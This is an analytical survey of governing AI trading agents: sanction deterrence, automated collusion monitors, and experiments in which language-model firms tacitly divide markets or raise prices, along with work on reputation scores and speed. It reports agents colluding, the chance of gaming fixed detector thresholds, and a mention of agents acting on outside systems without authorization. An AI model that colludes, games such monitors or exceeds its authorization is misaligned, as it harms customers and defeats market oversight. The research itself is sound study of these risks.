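
| Rule for the seller | Evidence of compliance | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Never sell the same crate twice | A complete record with no second sale | One second sale |
| Deliver by Friday | One delivery by Friday | A complete record up to Friday with no delivery |
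| Deliver (no deadline) | One delivery | No record is ever long enough |

A monitor that misses some events can prove that a seller broke a prohibition, but not that the seller obeyed it. If the seller has a duty to deliver, one reliable sighting of the crate on the buyer's doorstep proves that the seller complied. A missing record does not prove a breach, because the monitor may have missed the delivery.

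An electronic institution keeps a complete log of messages, so the monitor can establish who sent what, when and in what order. For anything that happens outside the message channel, it has only reports. If the seller claims to have delivered and the buyer denies it, the monitor can't tell from the log who is right.

A market can reduce the problem by making the seller file a receipt signed by the buyer by Friday. The monitor can check without error whether the receipt has arrived, because the receipt is a message. The remaining disputes are about forged receipts and buyers who refuse to sign. These are probably rarer than disputes about missing records, but a person or an independent courier still has to settle them.

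Some norms concern the reason for an action. A ban on collusion depends partly on whether firms are coordinating, but the monitor in *Institutional AI* measures quantities and market shares. A firm might concentrate on one product because it makes that product more cheaply. To allow for this, *Institutional AI* bases its thresholds on what firms would produce if they competed and what they would produce as a monopoly. When the figures cross the thresholds, the monitor reports a "probable violation". The word "probable" is accurate because the same figures could come from an agreement, separate learning or chance.

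Lowering any threshold catches more breaches but also produces more false accusations. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set theirs to produce few false accusations, to avoid discouraging normal competition, and accepted that the monitor would miss some breaches in the early rounds. They acknowledge that traders may learn to exploit fixed thresholds, for instance by staying just below them.

### When does a sanction deter?

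A self-interested trader compares what it gains from a breach with what it expects to lose. Suppose a seller can gain Δπ by sending stale fish instead of fresh. If the market sanctions such a breach with probability p, and the sanction costs the seller S, the average result of cheating is:

Δπ − pS

Cheating does not pay if this is zero or less, which gives the deterrence condition:

pS ≥ Δπ

If a breach earns the seller 20 and has a 25 per cent chance of being sanctioned, the sanction S must be at least 20 ÷ 0.25 = 80. Over four breaches, the seller gains 80 and on average suffers one sanction of 80, so it breaks even. A fine equal to the gain from one breach would be too small, because the seller would keep the profit from the other three. If the market confiscates the 20 gained from the sanctioned breach, an additional fine of 60 is enough.

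False accusations weaken the deterrent, because an honest seller then risks the sanction too. If the monitor wrongly sanctions honest sellers with probability f, what matters is the extra risk that comes from cheating:

(p − f)S ≥ Δπ

If f is 5 per cent, the sanction in the example must rise from 80 to 100. If a monitor sanctions honest and dishonest sellers equally often, no fine will deter anybody.

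For repeated trading, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition as pS ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the extra profit from collusion *per round* and p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction *within the monitoring window*. They call the condition sufficient, but it isn't if the window is longer than one round.

Suppose the market reviews the record every five rounds and has a 25 per cent chance of catching the firms. With a gain of 20 per round, a sanction of 80 satisfies the formula as written, because 0.25 × 80 = 20. But each firm gains 100 over the five rounds and loses only 20 on average. For a window of k rounds, the condition has to be:

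pS ≥ kΔπ

The sanction must then cost at least 400. The original formula is correct if p is the chance of detection in each round and the sanction ends the collusion. In that case, a firm colludes for an average of four rounds before the market catches it, so it gains an average of 80 and loses 80 to the sanction.

This matters in practice because monitors need time to recognize a pattern. In the simulated markets where the institution took any action, the first sanction took effect at around round 5 on average. The ladder starts with a warning, which costs nothing. After that, the fines are 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As an illustration, take a firm that earns $800 a round when it competes and $1,000 when it colludes. It receives a warning in round 5 and a higher fine in each round from round 6:

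| Round | Extra profit from colluding | Fine | Total advantage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 6 | $200 | $350 | $850 |
| 7 | $200 | $750 | $300 |
| 8 | $200 | $1,000 | −$500 |

The fines leave a firm worse off if it keeps colluding, which gives it a good reason to stop. But a firm that stops at the warning keeps the whole $1,000. In this example the ladder deters long-running collusion but not short bursts of it. The designer could deter short bursts too by basing the fine on the profit from all the rounds in which the pattern was visible, but that would also make a false accusation more costly.

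Delay may also help the offender because S is a *discounted* loss, so later losses count for less. A fine next month does little to deter a program whose owner plans to retire it next week.

The condition also assumes that traders know p and S and weigh them correctly. A 1 per cent chance of losing 2,000 has the same average cost as a 25 per cent chance of losing 80, but an agent that learns only from its own experience may respond to them very differently. After 50 breaches at a 1 per cent risk, about 60 per cent of such agents would never have been sanctioned and would have learned that cheating is safe. At a 25 per cent risk, almost all would have been sanctioned several times. For such agents, frequent small penalties are likely to work better than rare large ones. Agents that can read may not need to learn about penalties from experience. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give each language-model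 firm a notice every round with its current status and any penalties it is paying.

### What can a machine lose?

A trading program usually has no money or reputation of its own. The money in its account belongs to its principal, and losing it does not hurt the program. The deterrence condition therefore works only if S is a loss that changes what someone or something does next.

A fine can directly change the behaviour of a program that chooses its actions by a number the fine reduces, such as a reinforcement learner whose reward is its profit after penalties. A program with a fixed pricing rule will behave the same way, however large the fine, until a person rewrites the rule. The firms in *Institutional AI* fall between these two cases. They are instructed to maximize long-run profit, and they see their past profits and penalties as text. Whether a fine restrains them depends on how the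 language model responds to that text, which only an experiment can establish.

The fine can also work through the principal, who loses money and so has a reason to correct the program or switch it off. This is slower than a direct effect on the program, but it doesn't depend on how the program makes decisions. It requires a principal whom the market can identify and who can pay. In the fish auctions that Cuni and colleagues connected, a person had to register with the auction house before a program could buy on their behalf, so the house could trace every purchase to someone it already knew. How far principals should be liable for their programs' actions is a legal question.

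Suspension works even on a program that has no money or feelings, because a program locked out of the market can't trade, whatever its objective. But it deters breaches only to the extent that the program would lose business. If an honest seller makes 10 per round, a five-round suspension costs it 50. If each breach gains the seller 20, the suspension deters cheating only when the chance of detection is at least 40 per cent. Suspension doesn't deter a program created for a single large fraud, because the program has no later business to lose.

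Suspension, like a bad reputation, does little if the owner can restart the program under a new name, because S then falls to the cost of opening a new account. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a taxonomy of measures against collusion that lists this "identity fluidity" as an open challenge, and a proposal to give every agent a persistent cryptographic identity, a digital signature that others cannot forge. This prevents one program from posing as another but does not by itself stop an owner from obtaining a second signature. To prevent that, someone has to limit how many identities each owner can have or make each one expensive.

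A deposit does the latter. If every new seller has to leave 80 with the market, an owner who abandons a program with a bad reputation also loses the 80, so the sanction in the earlier example works even against a trader with no history. The deposit has to grow with the possible gain from a breach. If a seller can gain 2,000 from one breach at the same 25 per cent risk of detection, the market would need to hold 8,000, which would keep out many small honest traders. For large deals it may be cheaper to improve the monitor, since doubling the chance of detection halves the deposit.

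A trader with nothing left to lose has no further reason to comply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore include rules that let traders recover from penalties. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a firm whose behaviour improves for two rounds in a row can earn a credit that reduces its fines. As with fines, this prospect gives a machine an incentive only if the machine's decisions respond to its standing in the market or its principal cares enough to intervene.

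## Do explicit norms restrain language-model agents that trade?

A language model running a firm learns of fines by reading about them, and we can't tell from the size of a fine how the model will react. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested how such firms react in 270 simulated markets. In a third of the markets the firms faced no rule against collusion, in a third they read a written prohibition, and in the rest a program fined firms that broke the rules. The fines changed the firms' behaviour a good deal, while the written prohibition hardly changed it on average. It is much less clear whether customers gained, because of how the researchers measured collusion.

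### Two firms and two products

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, designed the game on which the experiment is based. Two firms make the same two products, A and B. In every round each firm decides how many units of each to make, and the market then sets each product's price from the total quantity on sale, Q:

P = 100 − Q/2

Economists call this Cournot competition. Firm 1 can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, while firm 2 can make A for $50 and B for $40.

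A competing firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what its rival makes. If q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs of product A, firm 1's profit on A is:

(100 − (q₁ + q₂)/2 − 40) × q₁

Firm 1's profit is highest when q₁ = 60 − q₂/2. Firm 2, which pays $50 a unit, does best when q₂ = 50 − q₁/2. Both conditions hold only when firm 1 makes about 46.7 units and firm 2 about 26.7, which gives a price of $63.33. The firms' roles are reversed for product B, so each earns $1,444 a round across the two products. Neither firm can gain by changing only its own output, so this is the game's Nash equilibrium, which both research teams use as the benchmark for firms that don't collude.

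The firms could earn more by dividing the market. If each makes 60 units of its cheap product and none of the other, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. But firm 2 could then also make 20 units of A, firm 1's product. The price of A would fall to $60, and firm 2 would earn an extra $200 that round while firm 1 lost $600. Firm 1 could retaliate in the next round, so a firm that cares about the long run has a reason to keep to its own product.

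Lin and colleagues put two copies of the same language model in charge of the firms and told them to maximize long-run profit. The agents could not communicate, and they did not know each other's profits or that the game would end after 50 rounds. They saw the results of the last 15 rounds and wrote notes to themselves. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm took over one product completely. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was about 73 per cent of its equilibrium level. Full collusion would have reduced it to 67 per cent. Firms that abandoned a product did not go back to it, although one agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered doing so in its notes. GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market when the two costs differed by only a dollar.

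The prompt may have encouraged this, because Lin and colleagues told the agents that making very little of a product, "or even none", might be justified if it was expensive to make. Many of the six models they tested divided the products between them, but only a few held output down enough to make buyers worse off.

### The rule file and its enforcers

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three small commercial models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which gives six configurations. Every configuration played 15 runs under each of three regimes:

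- Ungoverned: the firms have instructions to maximize long-run profit and no rules about competition.
- Constitutional: the firms also read a fixed notice that prohibits coordinating output, specializing in some products while leaving others to a competitor, and restricting output to raise prices. The notice mentions possible monitoring, but nothing happens to a firm that ignores it.
- Institutional: a program monitors the firms and penalizes them under published rules.

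The system publishes the rules before the first round, in a file that sets out the ladder of sanctions from warning to fine to suspension. Each round then has five steps:

1. Each firm reads a notice with its own status, its rival's status, its penalties so far and advice on how to recover.
2. The firms choose their quantities.
3. A detector called the Oracle compares the market record with fixed thresholds. It is an ordinary program and does not use a language model.
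4. A second program, the Controller, checks whether the file allows the proposed change of status, applies it and logs it.
5. The market sets prices, and the firms update their notes.

The detector looks for four patterns: firms changing output in the same direction at the same time, firms producing suspiciously similar amounts for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and one firm concentrating on a single product. The Controller applies suspension cautiously. It rejected 244 suspension requests because the pattern had not lasted long enough.

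### The results

The researchers scored each run by two measures. For concentration they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares for a product. With two firms it ranges from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for a monopoly. For specialization they divided the standard deviation of a firm's two outputs by their average, which gives 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts of both products and 1 for a firm that makes only one. They then calculated how far each measure exceeded its equilibrium value:

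excess = (observed − equilibrium) / equilibrium

The two figures determine a run's tier, from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run is severe if specialization is more than 150 per cent above equilibrium, if concentration is more than 80 per cent above, or if specialization is more than 100 per cent above and concentration more than 50 per cent above.

| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
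|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe runs (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe runs (tier 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialization (more specialized firm) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in every configuration. The written prohibition had mixed effects, which nearly cancel out in the average:

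| Models | Mean tier when ungoverned | Change with written prohibition | Change with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | −0.80 | −1.67 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | +0.67 | −0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | −0.07 | −0.87 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | −0.13 | −1.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | +0.07 | −1.20 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | −0.20 | −1.33 |

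Grok-4 Fast divided the market less after reading the prohibition, and GPT-5 Mini divided it more. A market operator that relied on a written rule would therefore need to know which models its traders use.

Runs with the same models tend to resemble one another, so the researchers also ran a test that counts each configuration as a single observation. If enforcement made no difference, each configuration would be as likely to get worse as to improve. Six configurations can move in 2⁶ = 64 combinations of directions, and all six move in the same direction in only two of these, so p = 2/64, or 0.031. This is the smallest value that six configurations can produce, so the test confirms that the effect is consistent in direction but does not measure its size. The six observations also overlap, since each model appears in three of them.

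### What does the collusion score measure?

In an earlier version of Lin and colleagues' experiment, with older models, firms often settled on about 80 units of their cheap product and 5 of the other. Specialization is the standard deviation of these quantities divided by their average, or 37.5 divided by 42.5, which is 0.88. The equilibrium value is 0.27, so the excess is 2.24. The larger firm has 94 per cent of each product's sales, which gives a concentration of 0.89. The equilibrium value is 0.54, so the excess is 0.66, and the run is classed as severe.

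Yet these firms are not overcharging. Together they make 85 units of each product, more than the 73.3 they would make at equilibrium, which lowers the price to $57.50. Each firm earns $1,437.50, slightly less than it would by competing normally. It could earn more by making less of the product it makes more cheaply, whereas a colluding firm could earn more by making more of it.

The same arithmetic shows how the score treats other outcomes. Output is for each firm, with the cheap product first:

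| Outcome | Output | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus (equilibrium = 1) | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 46.7 and 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Overproduction | 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 1.34 | 4 |
| Full collusion | 60 and 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Shared restriction | 38 and 22 | $70.00 | $1,580 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Perfect competition | 100 and 0 | $50.00 | $1,000 | 1.86 | 4 |

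Under shared restriction, both firms cut output by similar proportions and keep selling both products. Customers pay the monopoly price, and the score is "no evidence". Under perfect competition, where neither firm tries to influence the price, each firm makes only what it can make cheaply. Customers get the best deal of any case in the table, and the score is "severe".

The tiers therefore measure how firms divide the products among themselves, which is only loosely related to the prices buyers pay. Enforcement clearly made the agents follow the norm against dividing the market. It may also have made production more expensive, because a firm that diversifies makes more units of the product that its rival could make for $10 less.

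The profit figures don't resolve the question. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report a "profit excess" of 26.6 for the ungoverned firms, but that number matches a comparison of the two firms' joint profit for a whole run, $79,829, with their joint equilibrium profit for a single round, $2,889. The ungoverned firms earned in a whole run what competing firms would earn in 27.6 rounds, so they did better than competing firms only if the runs lasted 27 rounds or fewer. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in Lin and colleagues' game, they earned just 55 per cent of the equilibrium profit.

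Joint profit fell to $66,815 under enforcement, but part of the fall comes from the fines. Average prices, or the consumer surplus measure that Lin and colleagues used, would better indicate whether the norms restrained the agents.

### Was it the fines?

The detector and the score use the same two measures, concentration and specialization, so a firm that learns to avoid fines for them will automatically end up in a lower tier. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether agents comply with the rule as the detector applies it, but a poor test of whether the rule achieves its purpose.

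Enforcement also came with different wording. The notices included advice to "diversify across commodities", which is a direct instruction to lower the score. The written prohibition contained no such advice and ended with a request that each firm choose the quantities that maximized its own profit. Even at equilibrium, a firm makes nearly twice as much of its cheap product as of the other, so it may not have been clear to an agent how much specialization the rule allowed. The experiment had no regime in which firms received the enforcement notices but paid no fines, so it cannot separate the effect of the fines from the effect of clearer text that the firms read again every round.

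Text alone can change what language-model agents do. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) summarizes a pricing-game experiment by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer. They rewound finished games, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and reran the games from that point. The agent then charged significantly more, though nothing else about the market had changed.

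The program took at least one enforcement action in 81 of the 90 governed runs. In total it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, nearly five fines per run, and suspended firms 12 times. If the published rules had deterred the firms in the way the deterrence condition describes, most of the fines would have been unnecessary. It looks more as if the firms divided the market, paid the fines, and then adjusted. An operator of a real market would have to budget for constant policing and for appeals from firms that thought the detector was wrong.

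The researchers also tuned the institution in the same game they later used to test it. They tried a small set of rule files, dropped those that failed to reduce severe market division, retested the best on a second family of models and varied some settings. They then stopped changing the file and collected new runs for the comparison. The new runs guard against mistaking a chance result in tuning for a real effect, but they don't show that the same thresholds and fines would work in a market with different costs or more products.

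Larger models might respond differently, by understanding the rules better or by finding ways around them. The firms in the game could only choose two quantities. They had no contracts to break, no messages in which to make promises and no private information to misuse. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that some of their agents had acted on outside systems without authorization, as in the attack on Hugging Face described in The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about*. A game with a fixed list of actions does not cover this kind of breach.

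### Written prohibitions in pricing games

Other researchers have tested written rules in games where firms set prices instead of quantities, and their results disagree. In Fish and colleagues' version, each firm sells one product, customers prefer the cheaper product but don't all switch to it, and a unit costs 1 to make. The competitive equilibrium price is 1.473, and the price that maximizes the firms' joint profit is 1.925.

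Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 agents play this game with two similar prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. In the first they stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profitability, and in the second they mentioned that a lower price can win sales. Both groups of agents charged more than the equilibrium price, and those with the first prompt charged more than those with the second.

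Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, in 21 runs of 300 rounds for each prompt. With the profitability prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the equilibrium price, compared with 29 per cent with the other prompt. Few runs came near the monopoly price, so the effect was weaker than with GPT-4. Adding a written warning from a regulator lowered prices, a better result than written rules achieved on average in *Institutional AI*, but some prices remained above equilibrium.

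A much weaker model did worse. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for certifying AI agents before they make market decisions, reports tests on a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The profit gain in this table is 1 for full monopoly:

| Instructions or intervention | Average price | Average profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 1.669 | 0.442 |
| The same, with a statement that behaviour will be monitored | 1.619 | 0.278 |
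| Maximize profit and avoid collusion | 1.900 | 0.188 |
| The same, with Wikipedia's definition of a cartel | 2.068 | 0.013 |
| Maximize profit, with fines from a "Warden" agent | 1.641 | 0.393 |

Agents instructed to avoid collusion charged almost the monopoly price. When given a definition of a cartel, they charged even more, but their profits barely rose. Successful collusion raises profits as well as prices, so the agents probably acted out of confusion rather than strategy, though customers would still have paid the higher price.

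Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Mini in another pricing game and report in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that the agents were sensitive to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' game, however, GPT-5 Mini moved further from compliance after being given a prohibition.

Such an instruction is easier to follow in the game where agents set prices than in the one where they choose quantities of two products. An agent that sets a price can avoid collusion simply by charging less, but one that chooses quantities has to obey bans on both restricting output and specializing. If it responds to the first ban by making more of its cheap product, it lowers the price but raises its collusion tier. The published tiers can't show whether this happened, but the possibility is a reason to be cautious about concluding that written rules don't work.

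An agent's instructions can also matter less than the model it runs on. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that in a book exchange among Anthropic's employees, replacing a small model with a larger one changed an agent's results about six times as much as telling it to be ruthless instead of cooperative.

### Fines, damages and extra competitors

The evidence is more favourable for enforcement than for written rules, but it is mixed. In *Position*, fines from the Warden agent reduced the average price only from 1.669 to 1.641, a change well within the variation between runs. A fine can influence a language model only if the model connects the loss with its own earlier decision and works out what to change. In *Institutional AI*, the notices helped firms do this by naming the offence and recommending a remedy.

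Garra had more success when the regulator reduced firms' payoffs by the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging, instead of fining them after a violation. Prices under the profitability prompt fell close to the competitive equilibrium, and prices under the two prompts no longer differed significantly.

The idea comes from the economist Joseph Harrington's model of a cartel that risks detection. In his model, a fixed fine has no effect on the price the cartel eventually settles on, because the fine is the same whether the firms overcharge by a little or a lot. Damages that grow with the overcharge give the firms a reason to keep the price down, and a higher chance of detection strengthens that reason. The fines in *Institutional AI* fall between the two because, above the minimum, they grow with a firm's profit rather than with the overcharge. They therefore take as much from a dollar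 earned through efficiency as from one earned through collusion.

The largest effect in Garra's experiments did not come from a norm at all. When an additional seller entered the market, prices fell below the equilibrium calculated for a market with such an entrant. Keppo and colleagues also found that the make-up of the market had a large influence. Their agents, which ran on DeepSeek-R1, had no rule against collusion in these tests:

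| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents that value long-run profit | 22% |
| One that values long-run profit and one that is short-sighted | 10% |
| One with full access to market data and one with less | 7% |
| Three agents that value long-run profit | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

Adding a third seller made collusion worse, and collusion weakened only with four or five sellers. Pairing a language model with an older kind of learning program also kept prices near the competitive level, apparently because the learning program could not interpret the language model's attempts to coordinate. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one barely changed the final price. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

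Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise found that mixing models from different companies did not reliably reduce market division. There is little evidence from either experiment that competition among AI companies will prevent collusion. More sellers, or sellers that use fundamentally different methods, seem more promising. These measures also work on agents that ignore or misunderstand every rule, although a market operator can't always find another seller.

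### Rules for making deals

Collusion is a case in which agents cooperate too well. In many markets the opposite problem is more common, because a buyer and a seller who would both gain from a deal fail to reach one. A simulation reported in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2026, and published in Spanish by Infobae, examined this problem. AI agents represented companies that might do business with each other, and the researchers varied four features of the market:

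- Disclosure helped most consistently. When companies revealed more commercially relevant information, their agents were better at finding workable deals.
- Greater autonomy helped mainly at a later stage, when agents had to move from evaluating a deal to committing to it.
- Visible reputations made agents more willing to approach a partner and propose a first meeting.
- A structured protocol, which fixed how the agents had to interact, reduced progress in the early and middle stages.

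The last result is awkward for advocates of formal institutions, who have relied on fixed protocols since the fish auctions. It is hard to know how much weight to give it, because the article doesn't name the models or report the number of runs or the size of any effect. The article also measures progress towards a deal, which would fall even if the protocol were stopping agents from making bad deals. The type of market probably matters too. In a fish auction the goods are in the hall and only the price is undecided, so a rigid sequence of messages leaves out very little, whereas two companies exploring a partnership may not know at first what they want to exchange.

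*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes an experiment that could clarify why structure hinders negotiation. Its agents negotiate how to divide something of value, sometimes in ways that leave both better off. One group receives only the general goal. A second must use prescribed types of message, but the messages are not checked. A third uses the same types, and a program checks and repairs the messages. If the second group does worse than the first, the format itself is the obstacle. If only the third does worse, the checking is the problem. The design calls for at least three models from two or more companies and compares every result with the best possible division.

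Disclosure is also more complicated than the simulation suggests. In Keppo and colleagues' study, sellers colluded more when both could see each other's past prices than when one had less data. A rule requiring more disclosure would have to specify who learns what, because sharing information about goods and needs helps buyers find suitable sellers, but showing sellers their rivals' prices helps them avoid competing.

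Reputation raises a similar problem of design. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace that compares open communication, where cheats risk only what others choose to say about them, with several formal mechanisms. One is a public score that starts at 1 and changes after every trade:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × outcome

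The outcome is 1 for a successful trade and 0 for a broken promise. A seller with a perfect record who cheats once drops to 0.9, then recovers to about 0.97 after ten honest trades. One who cheats in every tenth trade moves between roughly 0.85 and 0.94, which might look respectable to a buyer who doesn't know the formula. The score also doesn't depend on the value of each trade, so a seller could build it up on cheap batteries and then cheat on an expensive motor, losing no more than 0.1. Buyers in the marketplace can see the number of trades as well as the score, which helps them recognize a newcomer, but they would need to see the value of each trade to detect this strategy.

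## What changes when people and machines trade in the same market?

In the fish auctions that Cuni and colleagues connected to software buyers, the price falls four steps a second and the first bidder gets the fish. The rule is the same for people and programs, but a person who takes half a second to press the button bids two steps late. By then, a program set to bid at the price the person wanted has already bought the fish.

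Tomic and colleagues' admissibility check does not depend on how quickly or shrewdly an agent trades. People and machines can therefore follow the same norms and still fare very differently.

### People against programs

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from the continuous double auction, in which buyers can post bids and sellers can post offers at any time, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an offer. Many stock exchanges work this way. Experimenters give each buyer a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum. From these limits, they can calculate the equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand, and the profit each trader would make if every trade happened at that price.

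Much of this auction's efficiency comes from its rules. *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* (De Luca, Szostek and colleagues, 2011) describes a 1993 experiment by the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder with programs that named prices at random and were barred only from making deals at a loss. As a group, these programs captured nearly as much of the available gain as people did. Dave Cliff, a co-author of the review, later showed that this result depended on the shape of supply and demand. Even in Gode and Sunder's markets, profits were spread among individual traders differently than they were among people, so rules can make a market efficient overall without determining who profits.

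*Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson, Kephart and colleagues, 2001) reports the first experiment, run at IBM, to put people and programs into the same double auction. Each of the six sessions had equal numbers of people and programs, which the researchers called robots. In two sessions, the robots used a strategy called ZIP, which adds a profit margin to the robot's private limit and adjusts it as the market moves. A ZIP seller with a limit of $2.00 and a margin of 10 per cent asks for $2.20. In the other four sessions, the robots used recent trades to estimate how likely each price was to be accepted, then chose the price with the highest expected profit.

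The robots did better in all six sessions. De Luca and colleagues give these averages:

| | People | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 7,358 | 10,381 |
| Profit as a share of equilibrium profit | 87.6% | 102.6% |

A group can exceed 100 per cent by buying below the equilibrium price or selling above it. The profit row exaggerates the gap, because the two rows together imply that the robots had a higher equilibrium profit, about 10,100 against about 8,400 for the people. By this rough estimate, the people earned about 1,040 less than their equilibrium profit, while the robots earned about 260 more than theirs. Most of the profit the people missed went to nobody, because worthwhile trades did not happen or the wrong traders made them. Prices also stayed away from equilibrium. Das and colleagues had not expected this, because earlier markets with only people or only programs had come close to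 perfect efficiency.

Six sessions are a small sample, and no one replicated them for ten years. De Luca and Cliff (2011), in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux*, repeated the test with ZIP and added a newer strategy, which did significantly better than ZIP against people. A literature search by De Luca and colleagues that year found only four papers that had followed up IBM's work.

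Feldman and Friedman (2008) had people trade alongside programs in a simulated financial market prone to bubbles and crashes. The people earned less than the programs overall but more in the periods with the most crashes. Inexperienced people tended to destabilize markets of 10 traders but had little effect on markets of 30.

All these robots were programs. Tests of physical robots trading with people are few and small. In Tomic and colleagues' smart apartment, a Pepper robot bought a battery box from a person, but the researchers tested whether the sale followed the norms, not which side got the better deal. The evidence on speed, skill and disclosure therefore comes from people trading with programs on screens, and it may not apply to physical robots.

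### Speed

A large enough difference in speed can shut people out of trading. In 2012, Neil Johnson and colleagues suggested that financial markets have a time threshold above which people and robots trade with each other and below which robots trade only with robots. Cartlidge and Cliff (2013), in *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, looked for the same two regimes in controlled experiments with people and robots. The UK's Government Office for Science, which commissioned a report on experiments of this kind, describes the change from a mixed market to an all-robot one as abrupt. People can't trade in the faster market because they react too slowly, not because a rule excludes them.

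Speed matters in a different way when language-model agents do the shopping. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which each customer and each business has its own agent. A customer's agent searches a catalogue, exchanges messages with businesses, receives order proposals and pays for one. The researchers ran each experiment five times, using invented restaurants and building contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses.

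The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and rarely chose the third. The least biased result was from GPT-4.1 with contractors, where the third proposal was still chosen only 13.3 per cent of the time. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a business would gain more from answering faster than from improving what it sells. In a hybrid version of this market, a restaurant owner who answers messages between courses would lose most orders to a program that answers at once.

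That conclusion needs some caution. In a companion test of whether agents favour the business listed first, the three businesses were identical. If the competing proposals were also equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first. A stricter test would make the later proposal cheaper. Another experiment gives better evidence of harm. Increasing the number of search results each agent received from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results contact more unsuitable businesses, then accept a poor early proposal. They tested models from 2025, and newer ones may be more likely to compare offers before accepting one.

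A market operator could respond by setting a minimum response time, such as "no trader may act on an offer within three seconds of its appearance". People satisfy this without trying. Delaying every order by one second would not help, because the program's order would still arrive first. With the minimum, all the programs act at exactly three seconds, along with the quickest people, so the market also needs a fair way to break ties, such as a lottery.

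IBM's experiment offers weak evidence that slower robots can still win. In one session, the researchers made the robots sleep for about five seconds at a time instead of one, and they still beat the people. But a completed trade woke the robots early, so they could react to some events immediately.

The other common proposal is a batch auction, which collects orders for a fixed interval and then executes them all at a single price. Suppose a seller has offered a battery for $10, and then news arrives that makes it worth $12. In a continuous auction, the fastest buyer takes it for $10. In a batch auction with ten-second intervals, a person and a program can both bid before the interval closes. If the program bids $11.80 and the person bids $11.90, the person gets the battery.

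Batches reduce the advantage of speed without removing it. If a person needs two seconds to react, only the program can use news that arrives in the last two seconds of each interval. With ten-second batches, that is a fifth of all news, and with one-minute batches, a thirtieth. Longer batches are fairer to slow traders but make everyone wait, so they would suit a market for second-hand furniture better than one for fresh fish.

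The same idea might help with first-proposal bias. A market could hold all proposals until a deadline and deliver them together. Bansal and colleagues tested whether the order of search results, which arrive all at once, affects which business a model chooses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of the three positions about equally often. But the much smaller Qwen3-4B picked the business listed third in 57 per cent of restaurant searches and 67 per cent of contractor searches, so the market should also shuffle the list.

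### Bargaining skill

A batch auction doesn't help someone whose agent is a poor negotiator. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how much an agent's skill matters with real people and real goods. Sixty-nine employees told Claude, the company's language model, what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each then had an agent with a $100 budget. The market worked like a page of classified ads on an office messaging system. Agents took turns at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal, with no set bargaining protocol. Nobody could intervene once trading began.

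The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. People carried out the deals from only one of the all-Opus runs. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the goods exchanged included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

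For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Together, these estimates imply that an item would sell for about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus. The average price was $20.05. One broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus was, though the agents represented the same two people both times. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

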